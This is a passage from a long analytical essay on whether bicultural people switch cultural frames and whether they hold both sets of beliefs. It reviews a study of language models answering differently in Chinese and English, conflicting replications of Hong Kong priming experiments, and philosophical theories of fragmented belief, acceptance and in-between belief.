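A thought can come to mind unbidden without being a belief. A lapsed Catholic may find the words of a prayer coming back in a church and still think that nobody is listening. Similarly, a Chinese image could bring a Chinese explanation to mind for someone who stopped believing it years ago. The speaker who says "happy nuts" for pistachios has shown only that the Chinese phrase is easy to recall.

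### Language models that answer differently in Chinese

Language models are a useful comparison because their answers also change with the language of the question. In *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave psychological tasks in English and Chinese to models from an American and a Chinese developer, running each condition 100 times. The written tasks used GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5, which newer models have since replaced.

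When the models rated possible reasons for an employee's lateness, prompting them in Chinese shifted their ratings in the direction that psychologists expect of people. On a 7-point scale, collective causes averaged 3.05 in Chinese and 2.93 in English, while individual causes averaged 4.68 in Chinese and 4.74 in English. Language made no overall difference on a grouping task like the one with the monkey and the panda, and ERNIE 4.5 gave more relational answers in English than in Chinese, the reverse of the pattern among Beijing students. The models also mentioned more objects in a scene when they described it in English, although people from East Asia usually mention more of the background than Americans do.

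Hu and colleagues attribute these shifts to statistical associations in the models, not to stable cultural frames. If they are right, a system with no second worldview can still change its answers with the language, sometimes in the expected direction. A change in one kind of answer is therefore not enough to establish a second frame. The comparison doesn't show that biculturals lack one, because people may differ from these models.

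The models' inconsistency also suggests a better way to test people. Researchers could give the same biculturals several related tasks in both languages and see whether those who shift most on one also shift most on the others. Hong and colleagues describe culture as many small theories, so not all of a person's answers should shift together. But if a person's explanations of lateness, murder and divorce all shifted in the same direction, a common set of assumptions would account for that much better than quirks of wording.

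### How switchers look to other people

Observers often take the sceptical view of someone who switches and tend to think less of the person for it. West and colleagues had 97 White Canadian students read about Miguel Wong, a fictional Canadian with a Chinese father and a Mexican mother. In one version, Miguel was calm and introverted with Chinese people but energetic and extraverted with Mexicans. In another, he behaved the same way with both groups. A third, neutral version didn't describe how he behaved with either group.

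On a 7-point scale, the students rated Miguel's authenticity at 4.18 when he switched, 6.14 when he didn't and 5.23 in the neutral version. The highest rating is probably inflated, because that version described him as "consistent", which is close to calling him authentic. Even compared with the neutral version, which is a fairer comparison, his rating was about a point lower when he switched. Students who saw Miguel as less authentic also found him less likeable, trustworthy and warm.

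West and colleagues trace this reaction to a Western assumption that behaviour comes from stable inner traits, the same habit of internal attribution that the fish task measures. Someone who expects Miguel's character to explain what he does will struggle to see both versions of him as real. In another study they cite, participants in Britain, Australia and Germany thought a self that changes with its surroundings was less of a true self, while Japanese participants thought it was more of one.

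The same assumption may affect how switchers remember their own behaviour. West and colleagues also ran the experiment in which biculturals rated how authentic they had felt on a past occasion. Those who recalled switching gave lower ratings than those who described how they differ between their morning and evening routines. These ratings relied on memory, though, and research on introverts suggests some caution about that. Introverts feel more authentic while acting extraverted, but later remember feeling less authentic at those moments.

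The Canadian students knew that Miguel was quieter with some people than with others, but they knew nothing about his beliefs. Most people are similarly quieter with their in-laws than with old friends.

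## Whether the priming experiments replicate

Much of the argument so far assumes that cultural pictures change how biculturals explain events. The rival accounts are different explanations of this effect, and much of the dispute between them would be moot if the effect isn't real. In 2025 two teams published attempts to replicate the Hong Kong picture experiments. One found no effect in six experiments, and the other found an effect several times larger than the original.

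### Six experiments in Hong Kong

Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales ran their experiments between 2017 and 2022, with 2,671 participants in all. They preregistered each one, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance. Researchers who choose among analyses after seeing the data can easily find a pattern in noise.

They started with the original pictures, then kept changing the design to make the effect more likely to appear. For the second experiment they used a newer set of pictures, with less nationalistic Chinese icons and some European images among the Western ones, and asked participants to write about how the culture affected their daily lives. For the third they recruited people aged 30 or over, who might have kept a biculturalism from their youth that today's students lack. In the last three they used a picture in which the front fish stood out from the group, because Hong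 and colleagues had found an effect only with such a picture in 2003. They also fixed the language in the last two, in case answering in English had been cancelling out the effect of the Chinese pictures.

| Experiment | Participants | What changed | Ratings (d) | Written answers (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals (1997) | 303 and 75 students | | −0.380 | −0.716 |
| 1 (2017) | 369 students | Individuals randomised, not classes | −0.069 | 0.204 |
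| 2 (2019) | 434 students | Newer pictures, choice of language | 0.289 | −0.016 |
| 3 (2019) | 330 adults aged 30 or over | Older participants | −0.095 | −0.150 |
| 4 (2021) | 565 people aged 18–39 | Front fish stands out | −0.078 | 0.008 |
| 5 (2022) | 451 people aged 18–25 | Front fish stands out, English only | 0.169 | 0.099 |
| 6 (2022) | 522 people aged 18–65 | Front fish stands out, Chinese only | −0.002 | 0.046 |
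| Six replications pooled | | | 0.035 (standard error 0.047) | 0.036 (standard error 0.049) |

The last two columns show the difference, in standard deviations, between the group that saw Chinese pictures and the group that saw Western pictures. A negative number means that people's explanations were less internal after Chinese pictures, as Hong and colleagues predicted.

For the ratings, the 95% interval around the pooled estimate is 0.035 plus or minus 1.96 × 0.047, or about −0.06 to 0.13. The original estimate of −0.380 is far outside it, and even an effect a sixth of that size would fall just outside. This calculation assumes that the true effect was the same in all six experiments. If it varied, the interval would be somewhat wider, roughly −0.09 to 0.16 by my reckoning of the group sizes, but it would still exclude the original. (The pooled p-values in the article don't match its Z-scores,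 so the estimates and standard errors are the better guide.)

Bad luck is also an implausible explanation. The replicators calculated that each experiment had a 70% to 90% chance of detecting an effect on the ratings as large as the original one. If such an effect existed, the chance of all six experiments missing it would be about 1 in 30,000.

The only significant difference between the Chinese and Western groups in the main analyses was in the opposite direction from the one predicted. In the second experiment, students rated the internal explanation 0.58 points higher on the 12-point scale after Chinese pictures than after Western ones (standard error 0.24). Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales found a similar reversal in the fifth experiment when they analysed the students separately from the people recruited online. Some Hong Kong students may have been reacting against Chinese symbols, as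 people who define themselves as not Chinese did in earlier research. But the students' written answers in the second experiment did not show this reversal. Also, with two outcomes in each of six experiments, one significant result could easily arise by chance.

### Large effects from another team

Wang and colleagues also used cultural icons and the fish task, but did not preregister their study. Among 107 students in Hong Kong, those who saw American pictures gave more internal explanations than those who saw Chinese ones, by 1.48 standard deviations (95% interval 0.92 to 2.04). Among 272 mainland students the difference was 1.06 (0.71 to 1.42). Both differences are in the direction that Hong and colleagues predicted, which the table above shows as negative.

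Effects this large are rare in social psychology. These are large partly because Wang and colleagues measured explanations by averaging ten answers per person, while the original researchers used one rating. Averaging removes much of the random variation in people's answers, so the same shift equals more standard deviations. The shift was about 13% of the rating scale in Hong Kong and 9% on the mainland, compared with about 9% in the original 1997 study. The mainland result is therefore much closer to the original than it looks in standard deviations.

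The Hong Kong sample was small, with about 35 people in each group. A study of that size would detect an effect as large as the original only about a third of the time, and small studies that do find an effect tend to overestimate it. But chance is a poor explanation for differences this clear in two separate samples. Without preregistration, we can't be sure which analyses Wang and colleagues planned, but it would take very selective analysis to produce these differences if there were no real effect, so something in the procedure probably did change people's answers.

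Their third sample was 258 mainland adults born before 1978, whose answers did not differ significantly between the pictures. The estimated difference was 0.27 standard deviations in the predicted direction, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.66. The interval includes both zero and the original effect of 0.38, so the older adults may have responded a little. Better evidence comes from comparing the two generations, which the pictures affected differently (p = .006).

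Wang and colleagues acknowledge that older people might be less sensitive to priming. Another of their results makes this less likely, because older adults who saw Chinese pictures described themselves as more changeable and more tolerant of contradiction than those who saw landscapes. However, the questionnaire measuring this was unreliable, and among the students the American pictures raised the scores instead, which Wang and colleagues had not expected.

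### Where the procedures differed

Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales kept only local Hong Kong people in their samples, which meant removing 160 participants from the fifth experiment. Wang and colleagues recruited their Hong Kong students through a mass email and describe no such exclusion. Hong Kong's universities teach students from the mainland, so some of the 107 students may have grown up there. This could matter if the effect is now stronger in mainlanders, but Wang and colleagues found the larger effect in their Hong Kong sample.

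The two teams also gave participants different tasks. Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales asked them to write their thoughts about the culture or the images, while Wang and colleagues asked them how much they liked each picture and which country it symbolised. If priming works by making cultural knowledge accessible, several minutes of writing about a culture should be at least as effective as naming a country eight times. Writing might also make people more aware of the prime and lead them to correct for it, but Hong and colleagues' students presumably knew what they were looking at too.

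A more promising difference is in how participants were asked about the fish. In the Hong Kong replications, participants wrote their own explanation of the fish's behaviour before they rated it. A person who had just written that the front fish was leading would probably rate it as leading. Wang and colleagues' participants went straight to the ratings, so the pictures may have influenced them more easily. This could explain why the ratings in the replications did not change, but not why the written explanations stayed the same.

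Averaging can explain some of the gap between the teams, but only if there was an effect. In the most favourable case, where a person's ten answers share only the influence of the pictures, averaging multiplies a standardised effect by the square root of ten, or about 3.2. The original 0.38 would become 1.2, while the pooled estimate from the six replications, which is in the wrong direction, would become slightly larger in that direction.

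Participants may also have guessed what the researchers wanted. After naming the United States eight times, someone asked in several ways whether a fish is acting independently might well see a connection. In Springer Nature Communities' *Is China Now Bicultural?*, Thomas Talhelm, one of Wang's co-authors, raises the related possibility that participants don't have an American way of thinking and "just have stereotypes about what American culture is like".

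Talhelm points to the older adults to answer this problem, but their results only partly resolve it. People who grew up in a closed China may have absorbed less American culture, know fewer stereotypes about Americans, or have less practice at guessing the purpose of a survey. Any of these would leave their answers unchanged. The replications also gave hints, since Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales asked most of their participants which culture the pictures represented. If guessing explains Wang and colleagues' results, it must depend on the questions that followed.

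### Explanations for the conflict

Wang and colleagues found the effect online, and Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales found none in classrooms, so online testing cannot be what made it disappear. The replicators also wonder whether watching the pictures on a big screen with classmates made the original cues stronger, but Wang and colleagues found the effect when participants saw the pictures individually.

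Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales suggest that the pictures may be out of date, since young people in Hong Kong may no longer recognise Mr Bean or connect a cartoon of the Monkey King with Chinese culture. They did not test the pictures beforehand, which would have been worth doing. But participants in five of the experiments had to describe how Chinese or Western culture (or natural phenomena, for the neutral group) affected their daily lives. Those asked about Chinese culture could hardly have answered without thinking about it, even if the cartoon did not bring it to mind.

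Another possibility is that people already leaned so far towards internal explanations that the pictures could not move them. In the first replication, the average rating was between 8.66 and 8.83 in every group, and at least 84% of the usable written explanations were internal. A high starting point limits how far American pictures can raise the ratings, but it leaves plenty of room for Chinese pictures to lower them. The fifth experiment is the clearest evidence against this explanation, because its Western group averaged 7.31, close to the American group's 7.22 in 1997, and its Chinese group's ratings were higher than its Western group's.

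Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales think the most likely explanation is that Hong Kong has changed. Between 1997 and 2021, the share of people aged 18 to 29 who identified as Chinese in a broad sense fell from 31.6% to 8.1%. Participants in the fourth experiment, who were all under 40, said that Western culture influenced them more than Chinese culture did (4.95 versus 4.55 on a 7-point scale). If the frames stay accessible only while people keep living with both cultures, that could also explain why the over-30s did not respond to the primes.

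The main difficulty with the replicators' explanation is that Wang and colleagues found a large effect among students in the same city. Also, the replication's participants averaged 4.55, which is above the middle of the scale, so they still felt a fair amount of Chinese influence. A young person can stop calling themselves Chinese and still be familiar with how their grandparents explain things. The replicators checked whether the pictures worked on people who scored above the median for both a Chinese and a Western self, and found no significant effect. They describe their explanation as speculative, and they proposed it after seeing the results.

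The replicators consider it unlikely that the original finding was a false positive, because later studies supported it. I find this argument weaker than they do. They cite two studies from the early 2000s, but one was about Chinese Americans, and both share authors with the 2000 article. The replicators acknowledge that the more recent studies they cite did not set out to replicate the effect on explanations.

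The original experiment also assigned whole classes, rather than individual students, to the pictures. Treating its 303 students as independent gives an interval of about −0.66 to −0.10 for the effect. If the classes had 25 students each and classmates' answers had a correlation of only .05, the standard error would be about 50% larger and the interval would include zero. A false positive in 1997 would explain the six failures without assuming that Hong Kong society had changed, but it would not explain Wang and colleagues' results.

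### The wider record of priming

*Cultural Priming as a Tool to Understand Multiculturalism and Culture* distinguishes two main ways of priming culture. Frame-switching experiments use the symbols of particular cultures. Other researchers try to prime individualism or collectivism directly, for example by having people circle "I" or "we" in a story, and they expect this to work on people with only one culture too.

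There is far more research on priming individualism and collectivism. Oyserman and Lee (2008), in *Does Culture Influence What and How We Think?*, combined 67 studies with 6,240 participants and found an average effect of 0.34 standard deviations. The effect was larger for styles of thinking (0.54) than for values (0.29). They excluded a study that used cultural icons because it was unclear what icons of another country would prime, so their result is only indirect evidence about the effects of pictures of dragons and flags.

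The average effect is also probably too high. When Oyserman and Lee used a standard correction for unpublished studies, which added 24 hypothetical missing results, the average fell to 0.17. The median study had 63 participants. If the true effect is 0.17, a two-group study of that size would detect it about one time in ten. If most published studies still report success, many failures must be missing from the literature or the published findings must be overstated.

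Preregistered research has been less encouraging. *Self-construal priming does not shift self-descriptions, value endorsement, or social obligation judgment* (Wu) repeated a well-known 1999 experiment, this time with 468 participants in Shenzhen. Some read a story about a general who chose a warrior to benefit either his family or himself, and others circled "we" or "I" in a passage. Neither task changed how people described themselves, what they valued, or whether they thought someone had a duty to help a friend. *Experimental priming of independent and interdependent activity* (Magid, Sarkol and Mesoudi, 2017) also found no effect on psychological measures that differ between cultures.

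These failures involve a different kind of prime, but a related failure bears directly on the mechanism that Hong and colleagues borrowed. In 1979 Srull and Wyer reported that people who had worked with hostile sentences judged a man's ambiguous behaviour as more hostile. The *Registered Replication Report on Srull and Wyer (1979)* (2018) describes repeats of this experiment in many laboratories. The prime changed one set of ratings by less than a tenth of a point in the predicted direction, and ratings of the man's ambiguous behaviours by about as much in the opposite direction. The fish task also relies on a primed idea affecting how people interpret something ambiguous.

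*Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* (Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues, 2024) collected 70 close replications of experiments in which a prime was supposed to change people's judgements, attitudes or behaviour. When an author of the original study was on the team, 12 of 18 attempts succeeded, with an average effect of 0.40. Independent teams succeeded in none of 52, with an average effect of 0.002. Original authors may know details of a procedure that others miss, or they may have more freedom or more reason to find the effect. Either way, an effect that nobody else can produce is a poor basis for claims about how biculturals think in daily life.

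Mac Giolla and colleagues left out experiments that measured only whether a prime makes related ideas more accessible. That kind of priming has a firmer basis. In Chiu's experiment, for example, Chinese Americans were slower to reject the word "freedom" after an American sentence. A picture of the Great Wall may well bring Chinese ideas to mind, but it is less clear whether those ideas then change what people conclude.

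*Priming Behavior* (Dai, 2023), a meta-analysis of 351 studies, found that priming had a moderate effect on behaviour (0.37), which survived several corrections for publication bias. Replication Index's *Priming* (2026) objects that effects vary too much between studies for researchers to predict their next result from an average above zero. They need a prediction interval, the range in which a new study's effect should fall. According to its reanalysis, that range is very wide and includes negative effects. The objection seems right to me, and it fits the Hong Kong results, where one team found a very large effect and another found none.

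Some cultural effects have held up better. *The effects of language use on responses in English/East Asian bilingual individuals*, a meta-analysis of language experiments, found an average shift of 0.27 towards the culture of the language, although language can change answers without activating a second cultural frame. In a recent replication, Cao and colleagues also found the difference between Americans and Chinese people in how they explain behaviour when they used a crime story, but not when they used the fish.

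Differences between nations can be real even if priming people with pictures has no effect. Wu suggests that culture works mainly through habits of thought that people build up over years, and that a few minutes with a prime cannot shift them. Someone with two sets of these habits might still switch between them, but only after a week with their parents or a month in another country. Picture experiments would not detect this kind of switching.

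### A study that could settle the matter

The two teams could design the next experiment together and preregister it. They would randomly assign local Hong Kong students to one of the two procedures, and within each procedure to Chinese or Western pictures. With about 2,100 students, 525 in each of the four groups, they would have a 90% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations in either procedure. Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales have already tested more people than that.

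If Wang and colleagues' procedure were the only one to produce a shift, the teams could change one part of it at a time. They could leave out the question about which country each picture symbolises, have participants explain the fish in their own words first, or ask everyone at the end what they thought the study was about. Another group could see no pictures and answer as they think a typical American or a typical Chinese person would. If the pictures mainly shifted the answers of participants who had guessed the study's purpose, and shifted them towards these stereotypes, the experiment would have measured what students know about Americans.

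The teams should also include young adults on the mainland with little exposure to Western culture, because comparing them with their more exposed peers would separate the effect of exposure from that of age. Finally, they could test some participants twice, several weeks apart, using different pictures each time and asking about a real crime as well as the fish. This would show whether the same person switches, and whether they do so even on a question that has a right answer.

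## Whether a person who alternates believes both

In the experiments described so far, researchers never recorded one person giving incompatible explanations of the same real event. But suppose that Lin speaks English at work and Chinese with her parents. Her colleague Daniel has failed his probation after missing several deadlines. In English, Lin says that Daniel is disorganised and would have failed even with a normal workload. In Chinese, she says that his manager gave him two people's work and that he would have passed with a normal workload.

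Each answer seems true to Lin when she gives it, so she isn't adjusting it to please her listeners. She has never noticed that the two answers conflict, but they concern the same fact and can't both be right. Some philosophers would say that Lin believes both, some that she believes one or neither, and some that the question has no plain answer.

### A mind with more than one map

In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), David Lewis describes three beliefs he once held about the town of Princeton. He thought that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant to within 20 degrees. The three beliefs are inconsistent, because east–west and north–south are 90 degrees apart and the three margins add up to only 60 degrees.

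Lewis explained this by saying that his beliefs fell into overlapping fragments and that different fragments guided him in different situations. One fragment contained his belief about the direction of the street, another contained his belief about the direction of the railway, and both contained the belief that the two were parallel. He believed a claim if it was true according to at least one fragment. By that rule, he believed each of the three claims but not all three joined by "and", because no fragment contained them all.

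Under the same rule, Lin believes both that Daniel would have failed anyway and that he would have passed. The two claims are in different fragments, both of which contain the facts about his deadlines and workload. But she does not believe the absurdity that he would have both failed and passed. Robert Stalnaker defended a similar rule in his 1984 book *Inquiry*, that a person believes something at a given time if any of their belief states at that time entails it. Lin would then believe both claims even while eating breakfast alone and thinking about something else.

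Philosophers often compare belief to a map by which a person steers. Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, prefers to compare it to an atlas. A single contradictory map would not explain Lewis's behaviour, because he did not act like someone who thought Princeton was geometrically impossible. In Egan's elaboration of the story, Lewis confidently points one way for north on Nassau Street and another way on the train.

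To predict what someone will do, we also need to know when they use each map, and the setting alone may not determine this. Egan takes Stalnaker's example of a shrewd chess player who gives terrible advice, and imagines him playing expertly and advising his classmates badly at the same moment. Similarly, Lin might give Daniel a low score on an English form while telling her mother on the phone, in Chinese, that he never had a chance.

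Describing a person who alternates as believing both leaves out which belief guides her in which situation. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, imagine a witness who confidently picks thin, bearded men out of police line-ups but confidently helps a sketch artist draw a fat man with no beard. A second witness does the reverse. Both have contradictory beliefs about the beard, yet they would accuse different people. Calling the witnesses uncertain would not help either, because they don't hesitate.

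Elga and Rayo propose describing such people with a table that lists what information is available to them for each task. Lin's table would have one row for explaining Daniel's failure in English and another for explaining it in Chinese. But they do not count everything in a row as a belief. They would say that Lin believes a claim only if her whole table predicts enough of the behaviour people associate with believing it. So Lin could be fragmented without believing both explanations, if one of them affects little besides what she says at dinner.

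### Whether fragments explain anything

Norby, in *Against fragmentation* (2014), objects that talk of fragments only redescribes the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Suppose we say that when she is at home, Lin blames the workload because her Chinese fragment is active. Norby argues that calling a fragment active is just saying that its beliefs guide what the person thinks and does. So we have said only that Lin reasons as if the workload were to blame when she is disposed to reason that way. If we added the conditions that make her do so, such as the language being spoken or the people she is with, those conditions would explain her reasoning and the fragment would be unnecessary.

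Norby argues that networks of associated beliefs can't serve as fragments. This would apply to the two networks of cultural knowledge that Hong and colleagues describe, though they may look like fragments. The links in such networks can be temporary, depend on context and be stronger in one direction than the other. A cue can also bring up one memory but not a closely related one. Speaking Chinese might remind Lin of what a manager owes to new staff, but not of her grandmother's views on lazy young men.

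Elga and Rayo reply that a table explains something if its rows are broad. If one row for "explaining failures in Chinese" correctly described what Lin says about Daniel, a nephew's exam and a politician's defeat, it would help us predict what she will say about the next failure. If every case needed its own row, the table would only list her remarks. Experiments would have to show how broad a bicultural person's rows can be, and the existing evidence is not encouraging. When Hong and colleagues used the story about the boy who broke his diet, the pictures shifted only one of the two kinds of explanation.

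In *The Fragmentation of Belief*, Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021) propose, more boldly, that fragments are real, separate stores in memory, and that people file information mainly under the place or situation in which they learned it. This makes the theory testable. If Lin's explanations depend on where she learned to give them, then even when she speaks English at her parents' house, she should still tend to give the explanation she learned there.

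Bendaña and Mandelbaum's evidence includes a 1994 experiment in which people read 13 messages about a warehouse fire. The fifth message said that the room where the fire started had contained oil paint and gas cylinders, and the sixth said that it had not. Ten minutes later, 90% of those who had seen the correction still referred to the paint or gas when answering questions about the fire. One gave "burning paint" as a possible cause of the toxic fumes. Yet over 90% remembered the correction when asked about it. Bendaña and Mandelbaum conclude that the participants believed both the original message and the correction, and used different beliefs for different questions.

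The experiment is a good parallel to Lin's case because it concerns the cause of an event. But the correction left the fire without an explanation, and participants were asked for one. Some may have answered with the only cause anyone had mentioned, without believing it. Bendaña and Mandelbaum rule this out by assuming that people believe whatever they rely on in reasoning that isn't merely hypothetical, but other philosophers reject that assumption.

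### Reasoning from a claim without believing it

Acceptance is treating a claim as true for some purpose without necessarily believing it. In 1992 the philosophers L. Jonathan Cohen and Michael Bratman each published an influential account of how it differs from belief. Cohen defines belief as a disposition to feel that something is true, and acceptance as a policy of using it as a premise. People can decide to accept a claim even if they can't simply decide to feel that it is true. A defence lawyer, for example, may accept that a client is innocent and build a case on it without believing it.

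Bratman was more interested in planning. Someone having a house built may assume that every cost will come in at the top of the estimate, because running out of money would be a disaster. They don't believe that every cost will be that high, and they wouldn't use the assumption if a friend asked what the house was likely to cost. On Bratman's account, a reasonable person can accept different things in different contexts at the same time, but their beliefs don't vary with context.

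Lin could be doing something similar. At work, she may reason from Daniel's character because her company's appraisal form asks about each employee's strengths and weaknesses, while believing all along that the workload was to blame. Or she may believe that he is disorganised and, at home, reason from the workload because her family discusses people that way. She may also have no opinion about why Daniel failed, and use whichever premise suits the conversation.

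All these descriptions probably fit many bicultural people, but they fit Lin less well, because each explanation seems true to her when she gives it. Lawyers usually know they are only accepting a client's innocence and would say so to someone they trusted, but Lin would insist in both languages that she meant what she said. If Bratman is right about reasonable people, Lin may believe both claims and be unreasonable in doing so.

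An observer can't easily tell belief from acceptance, though, and this is the basis of Norby's other objection. In his example, adapted from Stalnaker, a person hears "The man with the gold tooth stole my hat", knows that the tooth isn't gold, and goes along with the description to keep the conversation moving. During the conversation, the person behaves as if the tooth were gold. If all we can say about a fragmented belief is that it guides behaviour in some circumstances, the same is true of acceptance. Broad rows don't solve this problem, because a lawyer's behaviour in court is also systematic. To separate belief from acceptance, we have to look beyond the setting in which the person usually relies on the claim.

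### When there is no plain yes or no

People normally show a belief in many ways. Schwitzgebel, in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2010), quotes Gilbert Ryle's example of a skater who believes that the ice is dangerously thin. The skater tells people so, objects when they deny it and draws conclusions from it, but also skates warily, shudders, imagines accidents and warns others. Schwitzgebel thinks that believing something is being disposed to do enough of these things. Since people can have some of these dispositions and lack others, there must be cases of in-between believing, in which it is not quite right to say either that the person believes the claim or that they don't.

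Schwitzgebel compares this to a computer that is stable except after a print job. Someone who wants to play games on a plane can call it stable, and someone who wants to print a dissertation can call it unstable. The most careful description gives the conditions under which it crashes. A careful description of Lin would likewise list the settings in which she explains Daniel's failure by his character and those in which she explains it by his workload, and nothing further would settle which explanation she "really" believes.

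Not every missing disposition counts against a belief. If Ryle's skater doesn't warn anyone because he would enjoy watching them fall in, he still believes that the ice is thin. If Lin kept quiet at home about Daniel's disorganisation because her mother dislikes gossip, her silence would tell us little about what she believes. But as Schwitzgebel notes, such excuses must have limits, or we could defend any claim about what a person believes. And Lin actually says the opposite at home, rather than keeping quiet.

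Lin's considered judgements disagree with each other, unlike those of most people in Schwitzgebel's examples. One of those people is Juliet, a professor who sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent but is surprised whenever a Black student makes a clever remark. Some philosophers say that Juliet believes what she concludes when she thinks carefully, and that her surprise is only habit. That view gives no single answer about what Lin believes, because Lin's careful conclusions conflict.

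Another view is that a person's belief shifts, so Lin believes one thing at work and stops believing it on the way home. Elga and Rayo ask what would explain how quickly the belief returns. Before anyone mentions Daniel, something in Lin's mind already determines that she will blame his character if asked in English and his workload if asked in Chinese. A theory that omits this is missing much of what we want to know about her.

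Calling Lin an in-between case also has a drawback, because it can describe Lin's pattern accurately but gives us no standard for criticising that pattern. Someone who is slowly forgetting an old neighbour's name is also in between believing and not believing that it was Tom, but has made no mistake in reasoning. Schwitzgebel acknowledges in *How In-Between Cases of Belief Differ* (2015) that his account struggles to explain what has gone wrong in many in-between cases.

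### What would tell the accounts apart

Five signs would help show whether Lin believes both explanations or merely accepts one of them. The table applies each to her case.

| Sign | Test | If she believes both, in separate fragments | If she believes one and only accepts the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere assertion | A trusted friend asks whether she really thinks so | She says yes in both languages | She qualifies one of the answers |
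| Surprise | She hears that Daniel is thriving in a job with a normal workload | She is more surprised if she hears it in English | She is about equally surprised in either language |
| Action at a cost | She could hire Daniel with her own savings | Her decision depends on the language in which she considers it | Her decision is the same in both |
| Inference across frames | A cousin asks her in Chinese to recommend someone organised | She doesn't think of what she concluded about Daniel at work | She uses that conclusion only if she believes it |
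| Response to contradiction | Someone reads both explanations back to her | She is troubled and revises at least one | She says that one was only for a particular purpose |

None of these signs is decisive alone. A high-stakes decision can change what a person accepts as well as reveal what they believe. Lin might refuse to hire Daniel because the risk of being wrong is too great, just as the cautious planner assumes the highest price. If she recommended Daniel to the cousin, she might have forgotten her conclusion from work or might never have believed it. Reminding her of that conclusion would help to show which, because if she had forgotten it she would probably be embarrassed, like the friend in one of Egan's examples who goes upstairs to use a computer during a power cut and then remembers that it needs electricity.

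How a person responds to contradiction is probably the most informative sign of whether they believe both views. When Lewis's two fragments came together, he revised both beliefs and concluded that the street and the railway both ran roughly northeast–southwest. In a part of their theory that they call speculative, Bendaña and Mandelbaum predict that when two conflicting fragments are active together, they merge, and the person deletes the weaker belief or isolates it in another fragment. Part of their evidence is that people who change their minds often think they held their new opinion all along, so Lin might sincerely deny ever having blamed Daniel's character.

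A researcher should also ask again a month later. Bendaña and Mandelbaum describe conditioning research in which an association that an animal or person has unlearned in one place returns where they first learned it. If Lin settles on the workload while talking at home but blames Daniel's character again in her next English appraisal, correcting one fragment has not corrected the other. Lin also can't truthfully explain the contradiction by saying that she was answering two different questions, as people do when they explain an illness by both a virus and witchcraft, because she gave opposite answers about the same normal workload.

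Schwitzgebel's account doesn't need its own column because it mainly covers cases where the signs of belief conflict. For example, Lin might insist on both explanations but be equally surprised in either language. How we classify her may then depend on why we are asking. In *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, Schwitzgebel argues that when a case can legitimately be classified in more than one way, our choice can reflect our interests and values. Someone who will only ever read Lin's English appraisals could reasonably say that she blames Daniel's character, but this would mislead someone who wants her overall opinion, because she doesn't have one.

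The bicultural experiments measured very little that would show whether participants believed both views. The picture experiments recorded assertions, but nobody asked participants privately afterward whether they meant them. Most participants answered in only one condition, so researchers had no contradictory answers to show them. Chiu's experiment with "freedom" and "obedience" measured only how readily words came to mind. Ji and colleagues did test the same students in two languages, but pairing a monkey with a panda one week and with bananas the next is not contradictory.

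Research on integrative complexity comes closest to testing inference across frames, but it did not test whether a conclusion someone reached in one language was available to them in the other. None of the experiments measured participants' surprise at how an event turned out, or gave them a consequential decision that depended on the explanation. So even if the disputed picture effect is real, it doesn't establish whether biculturals believe both explanations.

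Most of the missing tests would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give bilinguals a detailed account of a real business failure and ask for explanations in each language some weeks apart. To measure surprise, they could ask for a prediction before telling participants how the same manager did at another firm. Afterwards, they could show each participant both explanations. The hardest part would be finding enough people whose explanations contradict each other, as Lin's do, rather than just differ in emphasis.

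### When two answers are a fault

Alternating between two outlooks isn't always a defect. Egan points out that a driver in Baltimore doesn't need to recall everything they know about the streets of New Brunswick. People have limited attention, so it is efficient to recall information where it is useful. Someone who could recall the streets of New Brunswick only while in Baltimore would be badly off, even if everything they recalled was accurate.

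Lin's two frames could be useful in the same way if she used them for different tasks. Thinking about character helps her decide what training to offer Daniel, and thinking about circumstances helps her decide how many people a project needs. Neither decision requires her to deny that the other kind of cause matters, so she could switch frames several times in an afternoon without saying anything false.

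Alternating becomes a problem when she uses both frames to answer one factual question. Whether Daniel would have passed with a normal workload does not depend on the language of the question. Being in Baltimore is a good reason to consult a map of Baltimore, but speaking Chinese is not evidence about Daniel. If her answer changes with the language, it depends on something irrelevant to the truth, and at least one of her answers must be wrong. Daniel could lose a reference because the form happened to be in English.

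Language could matter indirectly. If Lin heard most of what she knows about Daniel's workload from a colleague speaking Chinese, she may remember it better in Chinese, and her answer in that language would draw on better evidence. But that is a reason to use the same evidence when she answers in English, not to give a different answer in each language.

Even so, inconsistent beliefs can be better than consistent ones. Egan argues that people who form some of their beliefs unreliably may do well to keep those beliefs from affecting the rest. Suppose the evidence supports the workload explanation, and Lin blames Daniel's character at work because her office is full of careless talk about who is lazy. If she adopted the office view everywhere, she would be consistent but wrong in both languages instead of one. She should compare the two explanations against the evidence before settling on one.

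A person may also benefit from having two separate starting points. Bendaña and Mandelbaum describe a study in which people guessed the answers to questions such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, and were then asked without warning to guess again. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone, and the benefit was larger when the second guess came three weeks later. Bendaña and Mandelbaum suggest that the delay lets people draw on a different fragment, with different errors.

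Lin might get a similar benefit by explaining Daniel's failure to herself in both languages before she fills in the form. Averaging can improve an estimate of how likely he was to pass, but to find out what went wrong she would need to know, for instance, whether he also missed deadlines in weeks when he had only one person's work to do.

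## Whether people fluent in two AI risk frameworks hold both

Lin could test her two explanations against the record of when Daniel missed his deadlines. People who know two accounts of AI risk have much less evidence to test them against, because the accounts disagree mainly about things that haven't happened yet.

Suppose Ruth advises a government department on AI. She used to work with researchers who expect AI to overtake people at almost everything, and she still sees them most weeks. Her current colleagues are economists who expect AI to spread slowly, as earlier technologies did. When a former colleague asks whether AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, Ruth says there is a 40% chance. When an economist asks the same question, she says 3%, and each answer seems right to her when she gives it.

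### AI as the next electricity

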